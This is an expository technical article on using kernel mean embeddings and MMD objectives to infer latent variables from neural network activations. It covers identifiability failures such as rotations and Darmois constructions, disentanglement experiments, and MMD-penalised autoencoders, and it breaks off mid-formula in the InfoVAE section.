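# Inferring interpretable latent variables from neural network activations with kernel-embedding objectives

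## Activations, latent variables and kernel mean embeddings

A neural network processes an input in layers, and the list of numbers that a layer produces for an input is called an *activation*. A language model produces one at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). In large language models, each activation has thousands of coordinates. Anyone with access to the network can record activations, but they are hard to interpret. Ordinary training does nothing to give each coordinate a single meaning, so a property that a person could name in a word or two (the text is French, the review is hostile) may appear as a slight shift in hundreds of coordinates at once.

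Interpretability researchers look for descriptions of activation vectors that people can use. One approach is to assume that a few unobserved quantities account for most of the variation in the activations, and to train a second network to infer those quantities from each activation. Training requires an objective, which is a number that falls as the second network improves. Kernel mean embeddings provide a family of such objectives. A kernel mean embedding represents a probability distribution as a point in a space of functions, so one can estimate the distance between two distributions from samples.

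A few quantities may be enough to describe a long activation vector, because a long vector need not carry many independent facts. Li, Swersky and Zemel (2015) point out in *Generative Moment Matching Networks* that although an image has a great many coordinates, visual data often lie on a surface of much lower dimension. That activations do too is a hypothesis, and it could hold at one layer and fail at another.

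### One temperature, a hundred thermometers

Suppose a hundred imprecise thermometers hang in one room and a logger records all their readings every hour. Each hour's readings form an observed vector $x$ with a hundred coordinates. The coordinates rise and fall together because they share a cause, the true temperature $z$, which is not recorded. The temperature is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity included in a model to explain the data. For a neural network, $x$ is an activation, and nobody knows beforehand what the latent variables are or how many there are.

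To say anything exact about $z$ one has to write down a model. Let the temperature over the year follow a normal distribution with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. This is the *prior*, $p(z)$. Let each thermometer show the temperature plus an error of its own, also normal, with standard deviation 2 °C. That gives $p(x \mid z)$, a rule for getting from the latent variable to the readings, and a *decoder* is a trained function that runs in this direction. The *posterior* $p(z \mid x)$ runs the other way: it is the distribution of the temperature given one hour's readings. Bayes' theorem connects them:

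$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid z)\,p(z)}{p(x)},\qquad p(x)=\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz .$$

Every distribution here is normal. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of the hundred imprecise readings, the posterior has mean $(20+100\bar{x})/101$ and variance $4/101$. Its standard deviation is about 0.2 °C, about a tenth of the prior's. If the average reading is 23 °C, the posterior mean is 22.97 °C.

This convenience is lost when a neural network replaces the rule "temperature plus error". *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) covers this case, keeping the normal prior and normal noise but using a network to compute the mean and variance of $x$ from $z$. The integral for $p(x)$ then has no usable formula, and the posterior belongs to no standard family. Estimating the integral by drawing values of $z$ from the prior is very inefficient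 when there are many latent dimensions, because few draws land near the values that explain a given $x$ well.

The usual workaround is an *encoder*, or *inference network*, which is a function trained to map $x$ to a value of $z$ or to a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ that approximates the posterior. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that a single encoder serves the whole dataset, so a new $x$ needs only one pass through the network. Older methods fitted separate parameters for every data point. The encoder typically outputs a mean and a log-variance for each latent variable, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes. A *deterministic* encoder outputs only a value for each variable.

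*Generative Modeling* (2025) describes the variational autoencoder, a widely used model whose encoder and decoder are trained together, as a nonlinear version of factor analysis. Factor analysis is a much older statistical method that explains many correlated measurements by a few common factors. The thermometer example is a factor analysis with one factor. The review calls the normal prior of variational autoencoders a modelling convention, which limits what a good match to the prior can prove.

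For kernel objectives the distribution that matters most is yet another one. Run the encoder on every hour of the year and pool the outputs. The pooled distribution is the *aggregate posterior*, which Makhzani, Shlens and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Autoencoders*, write as

$$q(z)=\int q(z\mid x)\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\,dx .$$

If the encoder equals the exact posterior and the model is correct, the aggregate posterior equals the prior, because integrating $p(z\mid x)\,p(x)$ over $x$ leaves $p(z)$. In the thermometer example, the posterior mean has variance 3.96 over the year and each hour's posterior adds 0.04, which gives the prior variance of 4. A deterministic encoder that outputs only the posterior mean produces outputs with variance only 3.96. This gap is negligible with a hundred thermometers, but with one thermometer the output variance would be 2 instead of 4. Even a sensible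 deterministic encoder can therefore miss the prior when the data contain little information about $z$.

A gap between the aggregate posterior and the prior therefore means that the encoder or the assumptions are wrong, and one can close it by changing either the encoder or the prior. Makhzani and colleagues fix the prior and train the encoder until its pooled outputs follow it. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) derives the opposite step for a language model with continuous latent variables: once the encoder and decoder are fixed, learning the prior reduces to fitting it to the aggregate posterior. *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the match matters for generating images or text because every draw from the prior should then decode to a valid sample. It matters for interpreting activations because the prior is one of the few places where assumptions about the hidden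 variables can enter.

### Kernels and their feature maps

Pushing one distribution toward another takes a distance between distributions, and kernel methods build that distance out of a similarity between single points. A *kernel* is a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two points are and that equals an inner product of feature vectors, $k(x,y)=\langle\phi(x),\phi(y)\rangle$. The function $\phi$ is the *feature map*. (From here on $x$ and $y$ stand for any two points of the same kind. In practice they will often be encoder outputs.)

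Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, give a small example for points in the plane. Take

$$\phi(x)=(x_1^2,\;x_2^2,\;\sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2).$$

The inner product of two such feature vectors always equals the square of the inner product of the points. For $x=(1,2)$ and $y=(3,1)$, the inner product of the feature vectors is $9+4+12=25$. The inner product of the points is $1\cdot 3+2\cdot 1=5$, and $5^2=25$. We can therefore compute the inner product of the feature vectors without computing the vectors themselves. This shortcut, the *kernel trick*, makes it practical to use very long feature vectors, including infinitely long ones.

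A similarity function $k$ is a kernel only if it is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that $\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jk(x_i,x_j) \ge 0$ for any points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any real coefficients $c_1,\dots,c_n$. Every such function has a feature map, whether or not anyone can write it out.

The kernel that comes up most often is the Gaussian,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

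The number $\ell$ is the *length scale*. Two points much closer together than $\ell$ score near 1, and two points several length scales apart score near 0. Notation for the length scale varies between papers, so a setting copied from one paper into another's formula can be badly wrong. Li and colleagues divide by $2\sigma$ with no square, so their $\sigma$ is a squared length scale. Smola, Gretton and colleagues (2007), in *A Hilbert Space Embedding for Distributions*, write $\exp(-\lambda\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$, where $\lambda$ grows as the length scale shrinks. Muandet and colleagues use $\sigma$ for a length scale in one formula and for an inverse squared length scale in another.

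For the Gaussian kernel, the feature vector of a point $x$ is best thought of as the function $k(x,\cdot)$, a bump of width $\ell$ centred on $x$. These bumps and their combinations make up a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, a space of functions with an inner product. The inner product of a function $f$ in this space with the bump at $x$ is the value of $f$ at $x$, or $\langle f,k(x,\cdot)\rangle=f(x)$.

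### The mean embedding and the maximum mean discrepancy

The *kernel mean embedding* extends the feature map from points to distributions by representing a distribution $P$ as the average feature vector of its draws, $\mu_P=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[k(x,\cdot)]$. Given a sample, the average of its feature vectors estimates $\mu_P$. With a Gaussian kernel, this estimate is an average of bumps centred at the sample points, much like a smoothed histogram.

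The kernel determines how much information about $P$ is kept after averaging. A linear kernel, $\langle x,y\rangle$, keeps only the mean of $P$, while the kernel $(\langle x,y\rangle+1)^2$ also keeps the second moments. Muandet and colleagues report that the error of the sample average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a sample of size $n$, and that no estimator has a better worst-case rate.

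The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between $P$ and $Q$ is the distance between their embeddings, $\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert$. The name comes from an equivalent definition. Among all functions in the space with norm at most one, find the function whose average under $P$ exceeds its average under $Q$ by the most. That largest excess is the MMD, as Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show. Expanding the squared distance turns it into three averages of kernel values:

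$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x,x'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $y,y'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The formula compares how similar draws are within each distribution to how similar they are across the two. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, all three averages agree and the total is zero.

With samples $x_1,\dots,x_m$ from $P$ and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from $Q$, the unbiased estimate is

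$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_u=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

This estimate leaves out the comparison of each point with itself. Another common estimate includes those self-comparisons and divides the within-sample sums by $m^2$ and $n^2$. It is never negative, but it is too high on average because a Gaussian kernel has its maximum value, 1, when a point is compared with itself.

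Two tiny samples are enough to see the formula work. Let one sample be {−1, 1} and the other {−2, 2}, and take the kernel $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$, a Gaussian with length scale 1. With all pairs included:

| Pairs | Kernel values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| within {−1, 1} | 1, 1, 0.135, 0.135 | 0.568 |
| within {−2, 2} | 1, 1, 0.0003, 0.0003 | 0.500 |
| across the samples | 0.607, 0.607, 0.011, 0.011 | 0.309 |

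The squared MMD is 0.568 + 0.500 − 2 × 0.309, or about 0.45. Both samples have mean zero, so a linear kernel would have given exactly 0.

To show where the two samples differ, Gretton and colleagues define a *witness function*, which is proportional to the difference between the two embeddings. Here it is 0.26 at −1 and 1, and −0.19 at −2 and 2, so the gap is again 0.45.

The unbiased estimate on the same four numbers is about −0.48. It can be negative even though it estimates a squared distance, because unbiasedness only means that the estimates average out to the true value over many repeated samples. Two points per sample are too few for us to learn much about the underlying distributions from either figure. Smola and colleagues show that, for kernels with values between 0 and 1, the estimate from two samples of size $m$ lies within $4\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/m}$ of the true value with probability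 at least $1-\delta$. With a thousand points per sample and 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.24, which is still wide for a quantity of this size. The bound is loose because it assumes nothing about the distributions. They also found that tests based on such bounds are weak and that tests based on the estimate's large-sample distribution do considerably better.

A kernel is *characteristic* if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, are equal. Gaussian, Laplace and Matérn kernels are characteristic on ordinary vector spaces, but linear and polynomial kernels are not. For example, Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance when one has heavier tails. For a kernel that depends only on the difference $x-y$, the squared MMD is a weighted sum, over all frequencies, of the squared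 difference between the Fourier transforms of $P$ and $Q$. If the kernel puts positive weight on every frequency, this sum is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are equal. This guarantee applies to the full distributions. On a finite sample, a characteristic kernel with a poor length scale can still give a useless answer, especially in high dimensions.

### From a two-sample test to a training objective

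Statisticians were mapping distributions into function spaces of this kind before the idea was applied to neural networks, and Gretton and colleagues refer their readers to a 2004 textbook by Berlinet and Thomas-Agnan. In the same year, Fukumizu and coauthors introduced the kernels now called characteristic, under the name "probability determining". The practical problem was to decide whether two sets of measurements come from the same distribution, which is known as the two-sample problem. For example, a biologist might ask this about gene-activity data on the same tissue from two laboratories. In 2006, Borgwardt and coauthors expressed the MMD as a distance between embeddings, and Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues turned it into two statistical tests in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem*. The computation these tests require grows with the square of the sample size.

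Smola and colleagues then presented the embedding as a general tool. They argued that information-theoretic distances require partitioning the space or correcting for bias, whereas the embedding avoids density estimation altogether. Their paper used it to measure independence and to correct for differences between training and test data, among other things. The 2012 article by Gretton and colleagues collected the proofs and added a faster version whose running time grows only linearly with the sample size. By the time Muandet and colleagues wrote their review, the literature also covered embeddings of conditional distributions. A posterior is a conditional distribution, so this extension makes it possible to work directly with its embedding.

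The MMD became a training loss for neural networks in 2015, when Li and colleagues, and separately Dziugaite and coauthors, used it to train networks that generate images from random noise. The loss measured the distance between the distributions of generated and real images. Two properties of the MMD made this possible, and both also apply to training encoders.

The MMD can be computed from samples alone, while many other objectives need more. Makhzani and colleagues point out that the usual training of a variational autoencoder requires an exact formula for the prior. They replaced the term that uses this formula with a *discriminator*, a second network that learns to distinguish encoder outputs from draws of the prior. This let them match the outputs to a spiral "swiss roll" distribution without a formula for it. The MMD also avoids the need for a formula, without adding a second network.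 The witness function replaces the discriminator and has a closed form, which avoids the delicate process of training two networks against each other.

It is also differentiable whenever the kernel is. Let $z_1,\dots,z_m$ be encoder outputs and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ draws from the prior. For the Gaussian kernel, the gradient that Li and colleagues derive becomes, in terms of the length scale,

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\partial z_i}=\frac{2}{\ell^2}\left[\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j}k(z_i,z_j)(z_j-z_i)-\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{j}k(z_i,y_j)(y_j-z_i)\right].$$

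Training moves $z_i$ against this gradient, so each output drifts toward nearby draws from the prior and away from nearby outputs. In the earlier example, the encoder outputs are {−1, 1} and the draws from the prior are {−2, 2}. The draw at 2 pulls the output at 1 to the right with strength 0.303, the output at −1 pushes it to the right with strength 0.135, and the draw at −2 pulls it to the left with strength 0.017. The net push is 0.42 to the right. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks, then converts the pushes on all the outputs into changes to the encoder's weights. An output many length scales away from everything else gets almost no push, which is one reason the length scale matters so much in practice.

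The quadratic growth in computation is manageable because training can use small random batches. Li and colleagues used 1,000 real images and 1,000 generated ones at each step. At that size, the all-pairs and unbiased estimates give nearly the same gradient. Under a Gaussian kernel, the self-comparisons are constant and add nothing to the gradient, so the two estimates differ only by 0.1% in how strongly they push the outputs apart.

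Their results also suggest that the MMD works better on a compact code than on raw data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network trained on pixels reached an estimated log-likelihood of 147 on held-out images, where higher is better. The estimate rose to 282 when they first trained an autoencoder, froze it, and trained the network to match the distribution of its codes. Some of that gain must come from the autoencoder's decoder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

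For activations, a researcher records many vectors $x$ from one layer and trains an encoder to make some kernel distance small. The distance may be between the encoder's outputs and a prior, or between other distributions that should agree if the assumptions hold. It is harder to establish that the outputs are the variables the researcher was looking for, and a small distance is not enough to show this. In the room with the thermometers, an encoder whose output was 40 °C minus the temperature would match the prior exactly as well as one whose output was the temperature.

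## Why matching a distribution does not identify the variables

If an encoder outputs 40 °C minus the temperature, a researcher could spot the error by checking its output on a single cold day. Errors are harder to notice with two or more latent variables. Infinitely many encoders then match the prior perfectly, and almost all of them output something other than the variables the researcher wanted.

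Statisticians study this problem as *identifiability*. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of observed data. Their counterexample is a simulated coin. A program draws $z$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if $z$ is positive. The chance of heads depends only on $\mu/\sigma$, so no number of tosses can distinguish a mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 10 and standard deviation of 20. In practice, people settle for identifiability up to some stated symmetry, such as the order or scale of the latent variables. Identifiability is a property of the model, not the estimation method, so a better kernel or longer training cannot make an unidentifiable model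 identifiable.

### Rotating a Gaussian

Let $z$ have two independent standard normal coordinates. Its density, $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/2}$, depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation $Q$ preserves this distance, so $Qz$ has the same distribution as $z$. The MMD between them is therefore zero under every kernel.

Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard normal variables, where $z_1$ measures how formal a text is and $z_2$ how hostile it is. An encoder that rotates them by 45° outputs $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$. These outputs are also independent and standard normal, but each mixes formality with hostility. Requiring good reconstruction does not rule out this encoder, because the decoder can undo the rotation and produce the same activations.

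Factor analysts have dealt with this "factor rotation" problem for decades. In a linear Gaussian model with as many factors as measurements, the data determine only the mean and the covariance matrix. The covariance matrix of $n$ measurements has $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries, while the mixing matrix has $n^2$ unknowns. The difference, $n(n-1)/2$, is the number of free angles in a rotation, which is 45 for ten factors.

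If the decoder is linear, the latent variables can be identified by assuming that they are not Gaussian. For example, rotating a uniform distribution on a square by 45° turns the square into a diamond, and a characteristic kernel gives a positive MMD between the two distributions. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this idea to look for independent, non-Gaussian variables behind mixed signals. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, restate the classical theorem that if at most one latent variable is Gaussian, the data determine all of them up to order and scale. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) traces the mathematics to theorems about the Gaussian distribution from the 1930s to the 1950s.

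So one might hope to fix the problem for activations by choosing a non-Gaussian prior. With a nonlinear decoder, this fails.

### A rotation that depends on the norm

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, use a map that turns each point by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin:

$$h(z)=R(\pi\lVert z\rVert)\,z,$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is a counterclockwise rotation by $\alpha$ radians. They use it to scramble latent variables into observed data. It can equally describe an encoder's mistake, with $h(z)$ as the code that the encoder outputs when the true variables are $z$.

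The map leaves the standard Gaussian unchanged. Draws of $z$ at a given distance from the origin lie on a circle and are spread evenly around it. The map rotates all points on a circle by the same angle, so they stay on that circle and remain evenly spread.

Take the point $z=(0.9,\,1.2)$. Its norm is $\sqrt{0.81+1.44}=1.5$, so the angle is $1.5\pi$, or 270°. A turn of 270° sends $(a,b)$ to $(b,-a)$, and the code is $(1.2,\,-0.9)$. Three more points on the same ray from the origin show what happens to the coordinates:

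| True variables | Norm | Angle | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 90° | (−0.4, 0.3) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 180° | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| (0.9, 1.2) | 1.5 | 270° | (1.2, −0.9) |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 2.0 | 360° | (1.2, 1.6) |

As the first true variable, $z_1$, rises steadily from 0.3 to 1.2, the first code drops, jumps up and then stays constant. Over the whole Gaussian, the best linear prediction of $z_1$ from the two codes explains only about 1% of its variance.

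The codes lose no information, so the mistake is hard to catch. Rotating each code back by an angle of $\pi$ times its norm recovers $z$, and a decoder network can learn to do that. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct every activation, match the prior exactly, and still output codes from which a linear readout recovers almost nothing of $z$.

Uniform priors have the same weakness. Buchholz and colleagues describe rotations around any point inside a cube, where the angle of rotation depends on the distance from that point and falls to zero before the cube's faces. These rotations leave a uniform distribution on the cube unchanged. They can be confined to a small ball, so an encoder could recover the variables correctly nearly everywhere but scramble them in one region.

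*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) gives a more general method that works for any independent latent variables with smooth distributions. It converts each variable to a standard normal one through its percentiles, rotates the normal variables together, and converts them back. For example, if two independent variables are uniform between 0 and 1, the point (0.9, 0.5) converts to the normal values (1.28, 0), a 45° rotation gives (0.91, 0.91), and converting back gives (0.82, 0.82). The new pair of variables is again uniform on the square, but each new variable mixes both old ones. The paper concludes that when the observations are independent draws, no fixed prior over the latent variables is enough to identify them, whether or not they are independent under that prior.

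### The general result for nonlinear decoders

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many ways to explain the data with independent variables. They also showed how to construct families of such explanations.

The core of the argument is a construction that Darmois published in the early 1950s. Take any two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ and define

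$$g(\xi_1,\xi_2)=P(x_2<\xi_2 \mid x_1=\xi_1).$$

This is the percentile of $x_2$ among all cases with the same $x_1$. Percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of $x_1$, so $g(x_1,x_2)$ is independent of $x_1$. For example, let $x_1$ be standard normal and let $x_2$ equal $x_1$ plus standard normal noise. The construction then returns the percentile of the noise, $x_2-x_1$. If we start with $x_2$ instead, it returns the percentile of $x_1-x_2/2$, which is independent of $x_2$. Both pairs are independent, so we cannot tell from the distribution alone which pair is the right one.

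*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any observed variable could count as one of the hidden components if independence is the only requirement. For activations, this means a researcher could pick a single coordinate of the vector, declare it a latent variable, and build other variables independent of it. Any smooth function of the whole vector could also serve as the latent variable, provided that it and the remaining variables together form an invertible map of the vector.

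The result assumes an unrestricted decoder, and restricting the decoder can make the variables identifiable. Buchholz and colleagues prove that in three or more dimensions, decoders that preserve angles locally are identifiable up to shifts, a common scale, and the order and signs of the variables, again if at most one variable is Gaussian. Decoders that only preserve volume are not identifiable, even if one knows the distribution of the latent variables. But angle preservation is a very strong assumption, and there is no obvious reason for a language model's activations to satisfy it.

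### The disentanglement experiments

Around 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed several variational autoencoders meant to give each latent variable a single meaning, a property they called *disentanglement*. Most of these methods pushed the coordinates of the aggregate posterior toward independence. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) examined the approach with a theorem and a very large experiment.

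Their theorem shows that, for any prior with a density and at least two independent coordinates, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. A method that uses only the observed data cannot distinguish the original variables from the mixed ones. Codes that are disentangled with respect to one set are entangled with respect to the other.

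The experiment covered more than 12,000 trained models, combining six methods, seven image datasets, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. The models' scores came from six measures of disentanglement, all of which require knowing the true factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a model trained with a bad setting often scored higher than one trained with a good setting.

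Choosing a good model without labels was no easier. Reconstruction error and the other training quantities showed no consistent relation to the scores. Locatello and colleagues also tried picking settings on one dataset and using them on another. When only the seed changed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random model 80.7% of the time. With a random dataset and a random measure, the figure fell to 54.9%, barely better than chance.

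Codes *sampled* from the encoder's distributions became less correlated as the regularisation grew stronger, but the *means* of those distributions, which people usually interpret, generally became more correlated. The exception was a method that penalised the covariance of the means. This finding is directly relevant to objectives that match the aggregate posterior.

None of this proves that unsupervised methods must fail on real data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, and that training may happen to favour the right solution. The datasets were also small and mostly synthetic. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (2026), Nelson, Fumero and colleagues obtained state-of-the-art disentanglement on synthetic benchmarks by running linear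 ICA on the codes of a plain autoencoder. They distinguish codes that agree across training runs from codes that agree with the true variables, and they need additional assumptions about how the data arose to show that the first kind are also the second.

### A latent variable that goes unused

The codes have contained the right information so far, but matching the prior does not guarantee this. An encoder that ignores its input and outputs random draws from the prior also has an MMD of zero. Adding a reconstruction term normally rules this out, because the decoder needs the codes to reconstruct the input. The term may not be enough if the decoder can do well without them.

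Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, study a case of this kind. A language model can often solve one problem in several ways, and they want a latent variable $z$ that stands for the strategy. They split the model into a *router*, which reads the prompt and gives a distribution over $z$, and a *generator*, which writes the response given the prompt and $z$. During training, an encoder $q$ infers $z$ from the prompt and the response together. The standard variational loss is

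$$-\log p(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z\mid\text{prompt},\text{response})\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The generator starts out as a copy of the language model, which already produces the right distribution of responses without $z$. If it goes on ignoring $z$, the first term is as good as it can be on average. The response then carries no information about $z$, so the encoder can copy the router and bring the second term to zero. The useless solution is a global optimum, and training starts right beside it.

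Their remedy divides the generator's loss in the reconstruction term by the original model's average loss, so the term averages 1 when $z$ goes unused and falls below 1 by the fraction of the loss that $z$ accounts for. It also gives more weight to tokens to which the original model assigned low probability. These tokens tend to determine which strategy a solution follows, after which the remaining tokens are easy to predict. A separate weight $\beta$ multiplies the penalty for moving the encoder away from the router. Their analysis shows that the objective rewards information in $z$ only if $\beta$ is below 1.

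The benchmark has six families of arithmetic and algorithmic tasks, each with three strategies. To add 3, 7, 2 and 8, for instance, one can work from left to right or add two pairs first. Altabaa and Lafferty fitted Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to these tasks and then trained the split with a 64-dimensional $z$. They also did 504 diagnostic runs on randomly initialized models, with $\beta$ set to 1, 0.1 or 0.01. In their main test, they draw a $z$ for one problem, reuse it on another from the same family, and check whether the strategy stays the same.

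Both the standard loss and the new objective kept the responses valid. The standard loss left $z$ unused or unrelated to strategy, while the new objective recovered codes that carried a strategy from one problem to another. Giving the extra weight to *unsurprising* tokens weakened this effect. In the diagnostic runs, lowering $\beta$ did not fix the standard loss, but the new objectives worked once $\beta$ was small enough.

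This evidence comes from language models, although $z$ describes responses rather than activations and the objective uses no kernel. It also leaves the identification problem partly open, because forcing a model to use $z$ does not determine what $z$ will mean. The same region of $z$ could stand for different strategies in different task families. Altabaa and Lafferty also point out that $z$ may encode a superficial property such as response length instead of strategy, if that property carries more information and is no harder to represent.

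### Matching, independence and truth

Three statements about an encoder are easy to confuse: its codes match the prior, its codes are independent of one another, and its codes equal the true variables. The table shows which statements hold for each of five encoders, with a standard Gaussian prior.

| True variables | Encoder output | Matches the prior? | Independent? | Equals the true variables? |
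|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent, standard normal | $z$ turned by 45° | yes | yes | up to a rotation |
| independent, standard normal | $z$ turned by $\pi\lVert z\rVert$ | yes | yes | no |
| independent, standard normal | random draws that ignore $x$ | yes | yes | no |
| independent, standard normal | $(z_1^3,\,z_2^3)$ | no | yes | up to a rescaling of each coordinate |
| correlated normal | $z$ itself | no | no | yes |

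Matching this prior implies independence, because the prior's coordinates are independent, but no other implication holds. The last row matters most in practice. If formal texts in a dataset are less often hostile, then formality and hostility are correlated, and an objective that requires independent codes will make a correct encoder less accurate.

### What can restore identifiability

Extra information helps by adding constraints that the wrong encoders fail. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the intuition for data that come in known segments, with latent variables whose distributions change from one segment to the next. The variables must then be independent within every segment, which multiplies the number of conditions to satisfy. Four kinds of information matter most for kernel objectives:

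- related pairs of observations, such as neighbouring moments in a sequence, for which Klindt and colleagues prove recovery up to a rotation when the latent variables are Gaussian;
- several views, meaning different measurements of the same latent variables;
- interventions, in which someone deliberately changes one latent variable or the process that produces it;
- a known generative model, since Bayes' theorem fixes the posterior once $p(z)$ and $p(x\mid z)$ are known. In the room with the thermometers, the rule "temperature plus error" rules out an encoder that outputs 40 °C minus the temperature.

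## Training an autoencoder with an MMD penalty on its codes

The simplest kernel objective needs only the recorded vectors $x$ and a prior to draw samples from. An encoder and a decoder train together on a loss with two terms, one for reconstruction error and one for the distance between the distribution of the pooled codes and the prior. Since matching a distribution does not identify the variables, the codes may still be mixtures of the variables the researcher wants.

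Training repeats five steps:

1. Take a random batch of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and encode them as $z_1,\dots,z_n$.
2. Decode each code to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}_i$.
3. Draw $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from the prior.
4. Compute the squared MMD between the codes and the draws.
5. Adjust both networks to reduce the reconstruction error plus a weight $\lambda$ times the squared MMD.

Tolstikhin, Bousquet and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders*, give the loss as

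$$\frac1n\sum_i\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2+\lambda\left[\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(z_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,y_j)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD. With a fixed kernel, its middle sum does not depend on the encoder, so it does not affect training.

For some priors the random draws are unnecessary. If the kernel is Gaussian and the prior is a standard normal in $d$ dimensions, the average similarity between a code $z$ and the prior has a formula:

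$$\mathbb{E}_y[k(z,y)]=\left(\frac{\ell^2}{1+\ell^2}\right)^{d/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2(1+\ell^2)}\right).$$

*Closed-form Expressions for Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Applications to Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (2019) recommends using exact formulas in training because drawing new samples at every step adds noise to the gradient.

### The per-input penalty of a variational autoencoder

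A variational autoencoder also adds a penalty to a reconstruction loss, but it computes the penalty separately for each input, as $\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z))$, and then averages over the inputs. The penalty is zero only if the encoder outputs the prior for every input, in which case the code carries no information about $x$.

Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO Surgery*, split this penalty into two parts:

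$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)=I(x;z)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $I(x;z)$ is the *mutual information*, the amount of information the code carries about the input. The other term compares the aggregate posterior to the prior. An MMD penalty also compares these two distributions, but it omits the mutual information term.

In the example of the room with a hundred thermometers, suppose the encoder outputs the exact posterior, so that the aggregate posterior equals the prior. The MMD is then zero, but the variational penalty is $\tfrac12\ln 101$, or about 2.3 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), all of which is mutual information.

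This penalty need not do any harm, because an informative code also lowers the reconstruction loss. The outcome depends on the decoder. Suppose the decoder is flexible enough to fit the exact distribution of inputs for each code. The average reconstruction loss is then $H(x)-I(x;z)$, where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. Adding the penalty with a weight $\beta$ gives

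$$H(x)+(\beta-1)\,I(x;z)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

Altabaa and Lafferty prove the corresponding identity for a model's responses given a prompt. At the standard weight of 1, the information term vanishes, so an encoder that discards all information does as well as one that keeps it all. Above 1, discarding information lowers the loss. With an MMD penalty, the loss includes the full term $-I(x;z)$ for every value of $\lambda$.

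### InfoVAE and the Wasserstein autoencoder

Zhao, Song and Ermon (2019), in *InfoVAE*, a paper they first circulated in 2017, turned the reward for information into an explicit setting. Their loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(x\mid z)]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)+(\alpha+\lambda-1)\,D\big(q(z),p(z)\big),$$

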